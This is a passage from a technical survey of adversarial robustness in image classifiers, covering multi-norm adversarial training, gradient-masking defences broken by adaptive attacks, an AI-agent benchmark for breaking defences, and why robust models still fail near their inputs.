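Training for ℓ∞ limits the sum of the weights, so it does not favour A over B. Only an ℓ1 attack penalises having a few large weights.

*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) seems to conflict with this. It reports that attacks on adversarially trained models generally have to change more components than attacks on ordinary models, and concludes that adversarial training helps particularly against sparse changes. Both findings can hold, because the paper compares adversarially trained models with undefended ones. In one of Croce and Hein's tests with an ℓ0 attack, training for ℓ∞ gave some protection against sparse changes, but far less than training for ℓ1. Robust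 accuracy was 0.1% for an ordinary model, 7.3% for one trained for ℓ∞ and 40.9% for one trained for ℓ1.

### Training for several norms at once

A model meant to be robust in several norms must withstand any perturbation that is within the size limit for at least one of them. Its union accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly under all the attacks, so union accuracy can't exceed the model's lowest accuracy under any single norm.

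Adversarial training extends naturally to this case. The inner maximisation now covers all changes in the union, and researchers have tried several ways to carry it out:

- MAX runs a separate attack for each norm and trains on whichever example has the highest loss.
- AVG trains on the examples from all the attacks.
- Multi steepest descent (MSD), from Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, runs a single attack. At each step, it tries one move for each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most.
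- Extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), from Croce and Hein, uses only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, and only one of them per batch. It picks the norm with the higher recent error more often.

E-AT leaves out ℓ2 because robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes can also provide robustness to ℓ2 changes. A linear classifier that is right at two points is right everywhere on the line between them, so one that withstands the standard ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets also withstands every mixture of those changes. These mixtures include all ℓ2 changes up to about 0.61, which covers the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For a general classifier, the guarantee reaches only about 0.22, but Croce and Hein found that neural networks behaved much as expected from the linear case.

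The argument fails for a larger ℓ2 budget. When Jiang and Singh (2024) raised the budget to 1.5 in *RAMP*, E-AT had 25.5% union accuracy. MAX, which unlike E-AT trains on ℓ2 attacks, had 35.6%.

RAMP, Jiang and Singh's own method, takes the images that the model still gets right under an ℓ∞ attack. For those images, it pulls the model's predictions under an ℓ1 attack towards its predictions under the ℓ∞ attack. This is meant to preserve ℓ∞ robustness while the model gains ℓ1 robustness. RAMP also mixes in weight updates from ordinary training where they point in a similar direction to the updates from adversarial training.

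### What multi-norm training costs

The clearest comparison uses one small network, ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 in different ways. Croce and Hein measured the results in every row except RAMP, which comes from Jiang and Singh. The perturbation budgets are standard.

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| ℓ2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
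| ℓ1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| MAX | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

The best single-norm model has a union accuracy of 22.1%, and multi-norm training roughly doubles it. Compared with the model trained for each norm alone, MAX is 2.4 points less accurate under ℓ∞, 2.7 under ℓ2 and 10.9 under ℓ1. It also loses several points of ordinary accuracy.

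The choice among the multi-norm methods matters much less. RAMP's lead over MAX is 0.6 points, about the same as the variation between repeated training runs. Maini and colleagues originally reported 47.0% union accuracy for MSD and 34.9% for MAX, at a slightly smaller ℓ∞ budget. The two methods perform about equally in Croce and Hein's experiments, so much of the original gap probably came from how well each was tuned. Training time is a better reason to choose between them. In a fine-tuning test, one pass over the training data took 160 seconds with E-AT, 306 with MSD and 466 with MAX.

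A large model can lose more ℓ∞ robustness when it is fine-tuned for several norms. Croce and Hein took a CIFAR-10 model trained for ℓ∞ and fine-tuned it with E-AT for three passes over the data. Robust accuracy rose from 8.1% to 58.3% under ℓ1 and from 66.9% to 78.2% under ℓ2, but fell from 65.6% to 54.3% under ℓ∞. The fine-tuned model's union accuracy was 51.2%. RAMP later reached 53.3% from the same starting model.

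On ImageNet, RAMP reached 29.1% union accuracy with a vision transformer, compared with 23.4% for E-AT. The gain came from ℓ1 attacks, under which RAMP's accuracy was 6.2 points higher. Its accuracy was 2.4 points lower both under ℓ∞ attacks and without an attack.

All these figures depend on the relative sizes of the budgets, which researchers don't agree on. Jiang and Singh use an ℓ1 budget of 255 for ImageNet, while Scionis and colleagues use 40. For CIFAR-10, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) lists 24 as the usual ℓ1 budget, twice the value used above. A larger ℓ1 budget would lower the union accuracy and make ℓ∞-trained models look even worse.

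### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods have improved union accuracy further, though it remains low on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks and chooses among them for each input. Its union accuracy is 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 15.21% and 35.84% for MSD. It also has higher accuracy than MSD under each separate norm, so a better design can reduce the trade-off between norms. *S2O* (2026) extends Jiang and Singh's method with a penalty based on statistics of the model's weights, and reports the best union accuracy so far at two sets of budgets.

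Some papers instead report accuracy averaged over norms, which can hide low accuracy under one of them. The ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 in the table averages 38%, although its union accuracy is 6.3%. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports average ℓp accuracies between 52.9% and 54.0% on CIFAR-10 for six methods of training against several attacks. These averages don't show any method's accuracy under its worst norm.

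Figures labelled "union" need checking because they may not measure union accuracy. *Generalist++* (2025) reports accuracies for one model of 46.24% under ℓ∞, 65.09% under ℓ2 and 55.67% in a column headed "Union", but the last figure is the average of the other two. True union accuracy counts only the inputs classified correctly under both attacks, so it can be at most 46.24%.

### Attacks that no ℓp norm describes

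An attacker can also shift pixels slightly, alter colours or add compression artefacts. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models with nine types of attack, three of them ℓp attacks, at 20 strengths each. For each of the 180 combinations of attack type and strength, they divided the model's accuracy by that of a ResNet-18 trained against that attack and multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means the model is as accurate as that ResNet-18.

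A model trained for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ had the best average score, 67.76. A model trained only for ℓ2, with extra synthetic images, came second with 65.44. Training for more norms gave at most a small advantage here, and differences in training data could explain it.

The worst-case scores were far lower. Every model was less accurate than random guessing under at least one attack, and the highest worst-case score was 3.30. Attacks that move pixels around were generally the hardest to withstand. Taking the worst of 180 results is a severe test, because one strong attack determines the score, but it shows that none of these models was robust in general.

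Croce and Hein found that multi-norm training helps somewhat against attacks not used in training. They tested CIFAR-10 models on eight such attacks, including small patches, artificial fog and elastic distortion. The model trained with E-AT withstood all eight on 15.9% of images, compared with 8.6% for the best model trained for a single norm.

### Is it fair to test a defence outside its own threat?

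Someone who trains a model to withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 makes no claim about ℓ1 robustness, and might reasonably object to being judged on it. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that defences are generally not meant to withstand attacks they were not built for. The objection is stronger because there is no principled reason to treat an ℓ1 budget of 12 as equivalent to an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so a critic could make almost any defence look weak by choosing a large enough budget in another norm.

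Dai and colleagues reply that a real attacker can use several kinds of attack, including some the defender doesn't know about. They also want robustness to decline gradually, so that a model trained for ℓ2 changes up to 0.50 does not do much worse at 0.51. The objection is weak here, because no user could expect attackers to stop exactly at the training budget.

The objection is right that an accuracy of 7.8% at ℓ1 radius 12 doesn't mean the published 66.7% at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 was too high, because the two figures measure robustness to different perturbations. But the reply is right that people may use the published figures to choose a model, and a developer whose system attackers can reach needs to know about the 7.8%, which the ℓ∞ leaderboard doesn't include.

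## Which defences collapse under a better attack, and which lose only a few points?

Some defences fail even under the norm and budget their developers chose. Defences that work by making gradients useless have often fallen from a published robust accuracy of around 50% to about 10% or less under an attack designed for them. Adversarially trained models have usually lost far less. The robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues fell from 47% in a 2018 test to 44% under stronger attacks a few years later.

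### Three ways to hide a gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use "obfuscated gradients" to mean gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. They distinguish three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because part of the model has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero. With Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, the attacker can run the encoding as usual but replace it with a smooth ramp when computing gradients.

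Stochastic gradients come from defences that alter the image or the network at random. One ImageNet defence, for example, randomly resizes and pads each image before classifying it. Suppose one gradient component averages 1, and the randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. A single gradient then has the right sign 54% of the time, and the average of 100 gradients has the right sign 84% of the time. Attackers therefore average the gradients over many random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation.

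Vanishing gradients occur when an image passes through a long chain of computations before it reaches the classifier. PixelDefend, for example, replaces the image with a nearby one that has a higher probability under a generative model. If each of 100 steps multiplied the gradient by 0.8, only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of it would be left. Because the chain's output looks much like its input, the attacker can treat the chain as the identity function when computing gradients.

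### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from one leading conference, ICLR 2018, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. For some of them, the paper gives both the original figure and the new one:

| Defence | Dataset | Original test | Adapted attack |
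|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations such as cropping and compression | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and the new attacks did not undermine their claims.

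The second row of the table shows that adversarial training can also fail. An adversarially trained model with thermometer encoding was less robust than one with adversarial training alone. Its developers had trained it against a weak attack, so it never learned to withstand a stronger one. Their own results contained a warning, since adversarial examples made on a different model reduced its accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% it kept under their white-box attack.

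In 2017, almost no new defences came with a test against an adaptive attack (one designed for the particular defence), but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 13 defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a baseline model without the defence. They chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so we can't infer from this result what share of all defences would fail.

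The better attacks needed no new techniques. Developers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Some had also chosen a loss that didn't measure success properly. Suppose a defence rejects any input whose alarm score exceeds 1, and the attack maximises the wrong class's lead minus the alarm score. A perturbation with a lead of 10 and an alarm score of 3 scores 7, while one with a lead of 2 and an alarm score of 0 scores only 2. Even a perfect optimiser would return the first, which the defence rejects, instead of the second, which would have succeeded.

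One of the 13 defences, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to mask gradients. In each layer, it keeps only the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. If k is 1 and the two largest outputs are 0.51 and 0.50, a tiny change to the image can reverse their order, and the next layer then receives a completely different input. The model's output therefore jumps at many points, and the gradient at one image is a poor predictor of the output for nearby images.

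### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

A more recent defence looked convincing. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) reported that, without adversarial training, it reached robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

The defence copies each image at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4. It adds noise and other random changes and stacks the copies into one input. It then combines predictions from several layers of the network, because a perturbation that fools the final layer often leaves the predictions of earlier layers mostly right. A rule called CrossMax does the combining:

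1. Subtract each layer's largest logit from all of that layer's logits.
2. For each class, subtract the largest result that any layer gives it.
3. For each class, return the k-th highest result among the layers. The released code uses k = 3.

Suppose an attack fools only the last of three layers, and their logits for "cat" and "dog" are (5, 3), (4, 3) and (0, 20). The averages are 3 and 8.7, so an ordinary ensemble would predict "dog". Step 1 turns these logits into (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−20, 0), and step 2 changes nothing. With k = 2, CrossMax returns 0 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so it predicts "cat".

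CrossMax stops one overconfident layer from deciding the result, but it also makes the gradient less useful to an attacker. Each class's score depends on only a few logits, and which logits those are can change at every step of the attack.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code and attacked it in two ways. The developers had not released the larger models behind their highest figures, so the fair starting point on CIFAR-10 is 61.8% rather than 72%.

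| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Adapted APGD | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Best of both adapted attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

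Replacing CrossMax with a plain average made the largest difference on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues attacked this simpler model and then tested the resulting images on the real defence. AutoAttack had used the gradients of the full defence, which CrossMax and the random changes made misleading. These figures come from 100 images, so differences of two or three points could be chance, but the drop of about 50 points on CIFAR-10 is far too large for that.

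A simple test would have exposed the problem. The tester retrains the model's last layer so that every image is guaranteed to have an error nearby, then runs the original attack. On this defence, the attack found the error only 60% of the time.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that when they attacked their defence without tightly limiting the size of the perturbations, the perturbations looked like the target class to a person, as they often do for robust models. They hypothesised that a model with such interpretable attacks will also be robust. The re-evaluation provides a clear counterexample, and Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier one, ME-Net, which also had interpretable gradients but little robustness.

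The first version of the re-evaluation had a serious bug. It ran several attacks in a row and measured the 8/255 limit from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image, so some perturbations were ten times too large. Fort found the bug, and the table gives the corrected figures. The new PGD attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program tests them against the original data and defence, because a misclassified image is evidence against a defence only if its distance from the original has been checked.

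### Purification and other test-time defences

PixelDefend, one of a family of defences that try to clean an image before classifying it, fell to 9% accuracy under attack and added nothing to the robustness of an adversarially trained model. Defense-GAN, which replaces a digit with a similar one from a generative network, did better. Athalye and colleagues fooled it on only 45% of images, using adversarial examples they found among the generator's own images. A perfect version of the defence would leave those images unchanged, but the real version alters them slightly, which sometimes removes the error.

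Other test-time defences have a poor record too. According to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a 2022 re-evaluation broke nine adaptive test-time defences at once.

Newer purifiers use diffusion models, which remove noise from an image in many small steps. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) lists the best-known of these, DiffPure, at 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The figure comes from a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which runs only two APGD attacks and averages their gradients over random draws. This version includes no black-box or minimum-norm attack. Given how AutoAttack did on Ensemble Everything Everywhere, 71.29% is weak evidence of how well DiffPure would withstand an attack designed for it.

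Purifiers also slow attacks down, because every gradient has to pass through the purifier or an approximation of it. Athalye and colleagues argue that this shouldn't count as robustness, because an adversarial example that takes ten seconds to find instead of one still exists.

### What adversarially trained models have lost

The CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues lost much less accuracy, between 0.7 and 3 points depending on the starting figure. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues measured its robust accuracy at 47% and could not undermine the original claim. AutoAttack reduced it to 44.04% in 2020. In 2021, Pintor and colleagues listed the claim as 44.7% and the best evaluation as 44.0%.

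Other adversarially trained models in the same study show similar losses:

| Model | Budget | Claimed accuracy | Lowest figure by 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, digits | ℓ∞ 0.3 | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.7% | 44.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| Rony and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 0.5 | 67.9% | 65.5% |

Adversarially trained models probably lose only a few points because they were trained against a strong gradient attack. If that attack works, the model can lower its loss only by moving errors away from the training images, and exact verification on a small network has confirmed this. Later attacks mostly search the same loss landscape a little more thoroughly, so they find only the errors that the earlier search narrowly missed.

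This explanation depends on gradients staying informative during training. If the model can lower its loss by making gradients useless, or if the training attack is weak, the published figure can be far too high even for an adversarially trained model. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training lost 50 points, and Adv-Interp, the model with imbalanced gradients, lost more than 35. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

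### When a minimum-norm attack exposes masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds errors that a gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

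A minimum-norm attack can reveal the third and fifth signs in a single run because it has no preset budget. Suppose it finds errors for 70 of 100 CIFAR-10 images and nothing at any distance for the other 30. Pintor and colleagues record such failures as infinite distances, so the robustness curve levels off at 30%. The model's real curve must fall to about 10% by an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, where every image can become the same grey square, so the attack must have missed some errors. A fixed-budget attack at 8/255 would not reveal this, because some images should still be classified correctly at that budget.

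A success rate of 100% is much less informative. If an attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, as Brendel–Bethge does, it can always return a misclassified image, even if its search never gets closer to the original. An attack that starts from the original image can succeed at a large distance but miss errors nearby. For example, Ensemble Everything Everywhere had usable gradients for large perturbations but misleading ones within 8/255.

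Minimum-norm attacks also fail when the gradients they follow are bad. Pintor and colleagues ran three of them on one defended digit classifier. Even with the best settings chosen for each image, the median ℓ1 distance was 1.96 with Fast Minimum-Norm, 5.44 with Brendel–Bethge and 109.4 with Fast Adaptive Boundary. Someone who had used only Fast Adaptive Boundary would have overestimated the median distance by a factor of more than 50.

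Fast Minimum-Norm also depends on its gradients, and the paper that introduced it suggests averaging them over randomly perturbed inputs. Each iteration contains an ordinary PGD step, so testers can adapt the attack to a new defence with the same tricks they use for PGD. This adaptation matters more than whether the attack minimises the distance or works within a budget.

Passing all five checks doesn't prove that gradients are sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers now treat the list as a sufficient test, although it doesn't cover every case of masking. They are mainly concerned with defences that add random noise to the network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves said that the list might be incomplete.

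### Can an AI agent write the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. AutoAdvExBench tests how well AI agents can break defences. Each agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to produce adversarial examples. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of real defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. A defence counts as broken if an attack cuts its accuracy by more than half.

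An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises. It broke either nine or six of the 51 real defences, as the paper gives both figures in different places. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke the most real defences, 11, but only 13 exercises.

The agents worked in four stages, and most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures on real defences came early:

| Stage | Real defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
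| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Attack it with one gradient step | 13 |
| Attack it with many steps | 11 |

Many of the agents' failures came from old software. None of them broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. They also never found the right repair when a multi-step attack failed because masking had made the gradients misleading.

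The best of these agents reduced the accuracy of Ensemble Everything Everywhere only from 85.2% to 83.7%, while human experts, Zhang and colleagues, reduced it to about 11%. The agents did better against one purification defence, reducing its accuracy from 86.5% to 6.4%. They made no progress against another, but given their other failures, this is little evidence that it is robust.

The score also understates what the agents did on adversarially trained models. One such model, TRADES, has 85.4% accuracy without an attack, so an agent would have to lower its accuracy below 42.7% to count as breaking it. The best agent lowered it to 57.2%. If the model's true robust accuracy is above 42.7%, no attack could break it by this rule, and a perfect agent would score less than 51 out of 51.

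These agents used models from 2024 and early 2025. Models have since become much better at long programming tasks, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

### A 2026 defence without adversarial training

Habibi and colleagues claim 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for their defence, Oscillatory Predictive Learning. This is higher than the top AutoAttack figure on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 75.28%, although the tests differ. The defence replaces ordinary units with small oscillators that start in random states and pull one another towards a shared rhythm. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, then learns the labels.

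The defence faced more attacks than many earlier ones did:

| Attack at ℓ∞ 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| AutoAttack for random models, 20 draws per gradient | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 restarts, 5 draws per gradient | 76.10% |
| PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

Habibi and colleagues point out that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did worse than the white-box attacks. One would expect this if the gradients were informative. They also note that PGD succeeded more often with more steps.

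In the last row, by contrast, an attack that used no information about the defence beat every attack that had full access to it, by more than five points. This is the second sign on Athalye and colleagues' list, and it also revealed the problem with thermometer encoding. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce robust accuracy further. It is already about 70.6% in their own results, and counting only the images classified correctly under every attack could lower it again.

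The evaluation includes no minimum-norm attack, and all of its ℓ∞ tests use a budget of 8/255, so it doesn't show whether the attack's success rises to 100% at larger budgets. Its white-box attacks averaged each gradient over 5 or 20 random draws, whereas attacks on Ensemble Everything Everywhere kept improving up to about 100 draws.

Habibi and colleagues also trained a version whose oscillators have four dimensions instead of two. Its accuracy without an attack rose to 92.06%, but its robust accuracy was only 0.03%. They suggest that two-dimensional oscillators constrain one another so tightly that a perturbation can't push individual features in the direction an attack requires. The two-dimensional version may instead mainly hide its gradients. An especially informative test would be to make adversarial examples on the four-dimensional version, where gradient attacks clearly work, and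 try them on the two-dimensional one. If they succeed far more often than the examples from the ResNet-50, much of the claimed robustness probably comes from gradient masking.

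## Why do adversarially trained classifiers still err close to their inputs?

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) presents one of the most robust CIFAR-10 models. It classifies 93.68% of test images correctly without an attack and 73.71% under AutoAttack. For about a fifth of all test images, then, a change of at most 8/255 makes a correct classification wrong, even though the model was trained to withstand such changes.

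The best-supported explanation is that robustness learned on the training images carries over poorly to new ones, and that more data and larger models improve this only slowly. A conflict between accuracy and robustness may also contribute, as may the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Some of the remaining errors should hardly count against the model, because people misread the attacked images too.

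### Training covers one radius and one norm

Adversarial training maximizes the loss only over changes within a fixed budget. If the budget is 8/255, an error on a training image at 8.1/255 adds nothing to the loss. Neither does an error caused by a change that is small in another norm but exceeds the budget in the trained one, which is why a model can withstand ℓ∞ attacks and still lose nearly all its robustness under ℓ1.

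However, the loss pushes the boundary somewhat further than the budget, because it depends on the size of the margin and not just its sign. In a two-class problem, the cross-entropy at the edge of the budget is 0.64 for a margin of 0.1 and 0.05 for a margin of 3. Training therefore keeps raising the margin there even after the classification is correct, which usually moves the boundary outwards. This is consistent with the median distances of 11/255 to 13/255 on models trained for 8/255.

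Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained networks at several perturbation radii and attacked each at several others. At almost every test radius, the network trained at the largest radius did best. This suggests that a network doesn't simply become robust up to its training radius on new images. If it did, training at a small radius would be enough for a test at that radius.

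The limited training radius can't explain why Bartoldson and colleagues' model fails within 8/255 on a fifth of images, because training penalised errors within that distance, though on other images.

### Robustness that does not carry over to new images

On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified nearly all training images correctly even under attack. Its robust accuracy was about 50 points lower on test images, at 47%. Its accuracy on unperturbed test images was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalise was in robustness.

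Longer adversarial training can make these errors more common. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. They call this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the peak came shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates.

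| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy during training | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

These figures come from PGD, so they are probably a little high, but a drop of 8 or 23 points is too large to attribute to the attack.

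The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, kept the version of the model that did best on them, and came within 0.2 points of the best test result. Penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images did no better. Larger networks were more robust, but they still lost robustness late in training. The only method that clearly improved on early stopping was to combine it with 500,000 extra unlabelled images, which an ordinary classifier labelled. This raised robust accuracy from about 53% to 60%.

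### Why robustness needs more examples

Schmidt and colleagues prove that robustness can require far more training data than ordinary accuracy, even on a very simple problem. The problem has two classes, each made up of images that add Gaussian noise to an average image, and one class's average image is the negative of the other's.

Suppose an image has 10,000 components. The first class's average image has +1 or −1 in each component, in a pattern unknown to the learner, and the noise in each component has a standard deviation of 5. A learner given one image from this class can use it as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new image from the class, the true pattern contributes about 10,000 to the score. The noise mostly cancels out, leaving the score with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

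The individual weights are still mostly noise. Their average size is about 4.1, so an attacker who changes every component by 0.25 in the harmful direction lowers the score by about 10,200. That is enough to make the classifier mislabel roughly half of new images. The same attack would lower the score of a classifier with the true weights of ±1 by only 2,500, and that classifier would almost never be wrong.

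Averaging more training images removes noise from the weights:

| Training images | Average size of a weight | ℓ∞ change that fools the classifier on half of new images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.07 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 0.46 |
| 25 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 |

If the images have 100 times as many components, with enough extra noise that one training image still gives about the same ordinary accuracy, reaching a robust accuracy of 0.86 takes 250 training images instead of 25. For a fixed perturbation size, the number of training images needed for robustness grows roughly with √d, where d is the number of components. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. With too few images, every method has an expected robust accuracy of about 50% or less, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

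The size of the gap depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a problem in which every component is either −1 or +1. A classifier that first rounds each component to the nearer value undoes any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1, so it needs no extra data. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and a similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed. On CIFAR-10, the step made no significant difference.

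*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any number of training examples, there is a family of two-class problems for which a perfectly robust classifier exists and a perfectly accurate one is easy to learn, but every learning method averages less than 51% robust accuracy. These problems were built for the proof, so the theorem shows that such a gap between standard and robust accuracy is possible, but it doesn't show that photographs have one.

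Training on generated images tests this more directly. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used 20 million images from a diffusion model, and the network performed best at the end of training. With enough data, robust overfitting nearly disappeared. Yet the best model from this line of work had only 70.69% robust accuracy. The late decline that Rice and colleagues found therefore does not limit the leading models, although a shortage of varied, realistic data still may.

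### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

More data wouldn't help if the most accurate classifier were itself fragile. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem where it is. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Many weak features each equal a tiny multiple of the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

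With 10,000 weak features and a multiple of 0.03, a single weak feature gives almost no information about the label. But the average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses it is right 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03 times the label, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

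A better classifier would not avoid this problem. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of unperturbed examples, so a classifier with 99% accuracy must get at least four-fifths of those right, by following the weak features instead. The attacker can take an example whose strong feature is correct and shift its weak features until it looks just like one of these misleading examples from the other class. The classifier will then follow the weak features to the wrong answer, so it can get at most a fifth of such attacked examples right, which is 19% of all examples. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error rate is at most e, its robust accuracy is at most e · p / (1 − p).

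This bound holds even with unlimited data. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack, so in this problem robustness lowers ordinary accuracy by about five points.

Real models pay a similar price. In July 2026, Bunzel compared the defended models on RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture:

| Leaderboard | Mean ordinary accuracy of defended models | Mean gap, same or similar architecture | Mean gap, same architecture only |
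|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | −7.6 points | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.8% | −3.5 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | −17.5 points | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | −8.5 points | −8.5 points |

The ordinary models' accuracies come from published sources with their own training recipes, so the gaps don't measure the effect of adversarial training alone. The gap on CIFAR-10 has also narrowed, as defended models' average ordinary accuracy rose from 84.6% for those from 2020 to 91.4% for those from 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model beat the previous record for robust accuracy and had higher ordinary accuracy than their own smaller models. If robust and ordinary accuracy strictly conflicted, they could not both keep rising, so today's models are probably still some way from any such limit.

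Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that accuracy and robustness do not conflict on image data. They measured ℓ∞ distances between images of different classes and found that the two closest in the CIFAR-10 training set are 0.212, or 54/255, apart. A classifier that knew every possible image of each class could pick the class with the nearest one. If the classes are at least 54/255 apart, this classifier would be perfectly accurate, and no change smaller than 27/255 could alter its answer.

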